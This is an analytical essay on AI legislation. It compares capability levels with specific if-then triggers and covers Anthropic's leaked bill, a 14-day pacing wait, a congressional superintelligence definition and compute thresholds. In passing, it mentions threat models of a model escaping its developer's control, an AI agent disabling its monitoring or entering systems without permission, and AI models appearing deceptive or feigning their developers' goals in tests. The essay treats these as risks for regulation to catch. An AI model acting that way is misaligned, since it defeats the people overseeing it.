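In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

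This is an if-then rule with a clear duty and an independent judge, so it avoids two of the problems with AGI in the Microsoft contract. But the condition is so hard to meet that the duty might never apply. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

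Anthropic has been much more cautious in practice, applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. With the same evidence, the Commerce Department would struggle to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent. If a developer had already made its model publicly downloadable, a court order could not bring back the copies.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals. He also said that the $1 billion and 50-person figures came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and objects that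 workplace accidents do limited damage, whereas some mistakes with AI might be permanent. He adds that the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer under the workplace law that Cimino cited. Mowshowitz would let officials stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

Both concerns are reasonable, and one rule could address them. Officials could suspend a model for, say, ten days on an evaluator's finding. The suspension would then end unless a court extended it. A false alarm would cost a company ten days of sales. The government could act before the danger was imminent, but it could not keep a model off the market indefinitely without evidence.

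The evaluators would matter at least as much as the court, because they would supply most of the evidence. Anthropic's draft would require them to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but would let them certify themselves and take payment from the developers they check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Schools that inflate grades pose the same problem, except that here the developers also choose who grades them. The FRONTIER Act's licence requirement should help, but the developer would still pick its own verifier.

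### Waiting 14 days whatever the tests show

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law with a different kind of trigger (Amodei, 2026). His five principles for AI legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable.

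The wait applies without anyone having to decide whether the model is dangerous, how fast research is going or whether AGI has arrived. This is a considerable advantage after the dispute over whether AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The wait also ends automatically after 14 days, even if testers have found something alarming, unless another rule applies.

The wording still leaves a little room for judgement. It covers a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic could train a model slightly worse than a competitor's and argue that the wait does not apply. It also has to decide which research improves capabilities, since work on making a model more reliable may do so as a side effect.

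Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations. These figures are upper limits, because during each wait the company could continue its research with the previous model and would lose only the extra speed of the new one.

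Fourteen days may be enough for a few tests, but probably not for fixing any problems they reveal. The main value of this period may be to show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research at all, and whether outsiders can confirm it.

### Laws that define superintelligence

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as an AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them. GPT-6 Astra is a reasonable test of this wording because its results are published.

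| Characteristic | Why Astra might have it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Works autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives | Leading models finish some tasks that take a person a working week | They do worse when a computer cannot check the result, and "long" has no number attached |
| Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks | It scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than typical players | It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and the bill lists neither the domains nor the people |
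| Could potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", posing unprecedented risks | OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical, and a model that can write software might alter its own | Breaking into other people's systems does not show that it can usefully rewrite itself |

A determined lawyer could argue either side. The definition also sets a lower bar for performance than the word "superintelligence" suggests. A system that only matches people in most domains can meet it, so it is closer to a definition of AGI than to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds everyone's.

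The third characteristic is also odd in that it concerns danger more than intelligence. A developer with excellent safeguards could argue that its system isn't superintelligent, however clever it is, because it has no plausible way around human control. If a law relaxed controls on the system for that reason, the system might legally count as superintelligent again.

Fortunately, the bill's duties for developers depend on whether a system's training took more than 10²⁶ operations, not on this definition. The developer of such a system must join a testing programme run by the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that refuses may not deploy the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the term "superintelligence" when they advise Congress on how close AI is to it and how to respond, which could include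 nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill an exciting step with a handful of small issues.

The US government has since given the word a much wider use. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His explanation was that "it's not artificial, it's super". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Eight days after that deadline, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that people were still confused about what the word meant and how to use it, and that some agencies still wrote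 "AI".

Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. But if Congress adopted the new usage, the name of the highest tier would apply to the entire scale, including spam filters. A law requiring strict controls on superintelligence would then cover nearly all software that learns from data, or, more likely, lawmakers would need another word for what "superintelligence" used to mean. This order inflated the label more than any company's marketing has, and it did so because a president preferred the word, not because the scale lacked an upper limit.

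### What levels do better

A level gives people a short name for a long list of requirements. A laboratory worker who hears "biosafety level 4" knows roughly what to wear, what containment to expect and how dangerous the work is. Forty separate triggers would be more exact, but only specialists would remember them, and legislators and voters would find it harder to notice if someone removed one.

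Levels also encourage early preparation. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. A company can aim for such a standard years before it knows which ability a future model will develop first. This supports levels with definite requirements, such as ASL-3, much more than it supports a rule like "ASI requires strict controls", because nobody can hire staff to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet.

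The strongest argument for basing obligations on levels is that they can then cover dangers nobody has listed. AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a model that outperforms people at nearly everything can probably also do some harmful things that no test designer has thought of. Obligations based on its general level would apply even if no specific trigger covered those harms.

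Vague terms can also work in law when courts have enough cases to settle what they mean. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A standard is easier to write and covers situations nobody foresaw. Courts work out what it means over thousands of cases, which gives drivers a fairly good idea of what counts as careless. "Superintelligence" might acquire a meaning in the same way if there were thousands of cases. But only a handful of companies could build such a system, and the first case might come too late for the court's answer to be of much use. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that nobody can settle whether a regulatory trigger for AGI applies until someone has defined the category it refers to.

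### Objections to triggers

Developers can aim just below a trigger. A company that trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of just over 10²⁶ uses about 1% less computing power, loses hardly any ability, and avoids every duty that depends on the threshold. LawAI accepts that thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66, but considers them useful and necessary. The European Commission can add models below its threshold, which makes it risky to stop just short.

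How bad it is to aim below a trigger depends on what the trigger measures. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so a model slightly below a computing threshold may be just as dangerous as one slightly above it. If the trigger is the dangerous ability itself, a developer that keeps its model from acquiring that ability has achieved the rule's purpose. But a developer could also cheat by testing the model badly, which is why Karnofsky wants skilled testers with enough time to get the best possible performance out of it.

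Compute thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and better algorithms cut that number to a third each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Covered by SB 53 (above 10²⁶)? | Covered by the EU presumption (above 10²⁵)? |
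|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

On these assumptions, models with the ability will fall below both thresholds within three years. If the computing power used in the largest training runs also triples each year, those runs will by then use 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations, and SB 53 will cover models trained with about a fiftieth of that. The threshold will then miss the danger it was meant to catch while covering models that are no longer remarkable. Training compute also doesn't measure how much a system can do when it has longer to think. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better on ARC-AGI when it used more computing power on each puzzle, without any more training.

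The usual reply is to update the number on a schedule, and how well this works depends on who can change it. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the energy secretary can propose a new definition, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution, which is almost as hard as passing another law. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft rigid mainly because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

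Review also carries a risk, because every revision is a chance to loosen a rule. AI companies have sometimes relaxed a duty shortly before it would have applied to one of their models. This is less likely when the review date is fixed years ahead than when a review begins because a company is about to miss a requirement.

A list of triggers will also miss some new dangers. Karnofsky concedes this, and he thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A system that contributed to ten deaths a week in separate accidents would contribute to 520 deaths in a year without meeting that definition.

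Karnofsky replies that safeguards often work against more than the danger that prompted them. Security that stops terrorists from stealing a model for its knowledge of weapons also keeps them from getting any dangerous abilities that nobody has discovered yet. Lawmakers can also add a general duty to look for new risks and reduce them, as the EU has done. This duty covers risks that specific triggers miss, but it brings back words like "adequate" and "acceptable", on which developers and regulators may disagree. How well it works therefore depends on the people who judge whether a company has met it.

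A trigger can also be met without anyone acting on it. *Retroactive if-then commitments* imagines what cautious people might have written in 2020, such as a call to pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' goals. The post argues that AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that companies should now pause as if they had made the commitment. One can reply that people in 2020 knew less, and that some early signs of deception in artificial tests may have turned out to be less dangerous than they would have sounded then, but anyone can say this about any trigger after a model has met it. A written commitment at least gives critics a text to quote, and with an outside judge, the developer does not get to decide whether the original terms still apply.

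A proposal can be worded as a set of triggers without specifying the tests for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's plan for regulating frontier models on these grounds, finding that it described how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than how measurements would be made, how thresholds would be defined or which institutions would do the assessing. "If a model poses a severe risk, it must have appropriate safeguards" is worded as an if-then commitment, but it is no easier to apply than a rule about superintelligence.

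### Rewriting "ASI requires strict controls"

The sentence "ASI requires strict controls" does not specify what counts as ASI, which controls are strict, who must apply them, by when, or who checks compliance. A regulator might replace it with four triggers. The numbers are only illustrations.

| If this happens | How people find out | What must follow | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer plans a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or has spent over $1 billion on AI development in three years | Computing records and accounts | The developer notifies the regulator before the run and gives evaluators access | Regulator |
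| Evaluators cannot rule out that a model can break into well-protected systems without human help | Two weeks of attempts on copies of real systems, using a version of the model that does not refuse | No release until the safeguards have withstood 30 days of attacks by hired experts | Licensed evaluator chosen by the regulator |
| A developer finishes training a model that outscores all its earlier ones on an agreed index | Test results | The developer does not use the model for capabilities research for 60 days, while evaluators test it | Evaluator with access to the developer's records |
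| An AI agent disables its monitoring or enters a computer system without permission | Activity logs and reports from victims | The developer stops the agent at once, reports within 72 hours and restarts it only with permission | Regulator |

A company's lawyers would find plenty to dispute here too, such as the meaning of "well-protected". But the dispute would be over a few words that tests and evidence can clarify, and the developer would not be one of the judges.

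The four triggers differ in scope from the original sentence. They would apply to many systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Astra, for instance, would probably meet the hacking condition. They also cover fewer dangers. If a system was bad at hacking and its agents respected their permissions, it might have to wait 60 days but would then face no special controls, even if it could talk voters into almost anything or plan a coup better than any general. A regulator could add persuasion and military planning to the list, but people who worry about superintelligence worry mainly about what a system could do with all its abilities together, including abilities that no list contains.

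The rewriting also settles a political question that the original left open. Some supporters of "strict controls" want a permanent ban, and others want regular inspections. All of them can vote for the vague sentence, but those who want a ban could not vote for the table, because it allows a developer to build a superintelligence as long as it notifies the regulator, passes the tests and waits. Vague wording can help a law pass, but it leaves a fight over the law's meaning for later.

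The table is also open-ended at the top. The same duties apply to every model that meets all four conditions, even if one is vastly more capable than another. OpenAI's Critical tier has this problem too, and splitting it into triggers does not solve it. Somebody has to write further triggers with stronger duties before a model is capable enough to require them.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models contains a partial remedy. Companies that sign it divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. This resembles the promise Anthropic made and later dropped, but under the code the Commission can at least ask a company where its next tier is. The company still defines the tiers, though, so it could set the next one as far away as suits it.

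### Letting levels describe and triggers oblige

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if researchers, journalists and politicians kept using levels to describe AI systems, but only specific findings triggered legal duties. A company that called its model AGI too early would then mislead some readers but would not gain or escape any obligation. SAE International designed its driving levels to be used this way. Similarly, officials who order evacuations before a hurricane rely largely on maps of areas likely to flood, while the storm's category is mostly a way to inform the public about wind strength.

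Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses a vague definition of superintelligence to guide research and advice to Congress, and a numerical threshold to determine which developers have to cooperate. The definition would cause much more trouble if the $1 million daily fine depended on it.

The weakness of this design is that descriptive levels offer no protection against unlisted dangers, and that protection was the best reason to put levels in a law. The law could keep this benefit by using a level to impose a duty on the regulator instead of the developer. For example, if an independent panel found that a system outperformed the median skilled adult on most of an agreed list of tasks, the regulator would have 90 days to review its triggers and publish any changes. The developer would have no extra obligations until the regulator had written a specific rule. Companies would still have some reason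 to contest the panel's finding, since a review might lead to stricter rules, but much less than if the finding itself stopped a launch. A mistaken finding would create some extra work for the regulator, whereas under a rule like "ASI requires strict controls" it could halt a harmless product or leave a dangerous one on sale.

It would also be slow. Ninety days is longer than the gap between some recent model releases, and a regulator that needs new legislation to change a trigger could take years. The regulator would therefore need the power to set temporary triggers itself, but Cimino wants courts to guard against that kind of discretion. California's technology department has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions, which will provide some evidence on whether regular review can keep up with AI.
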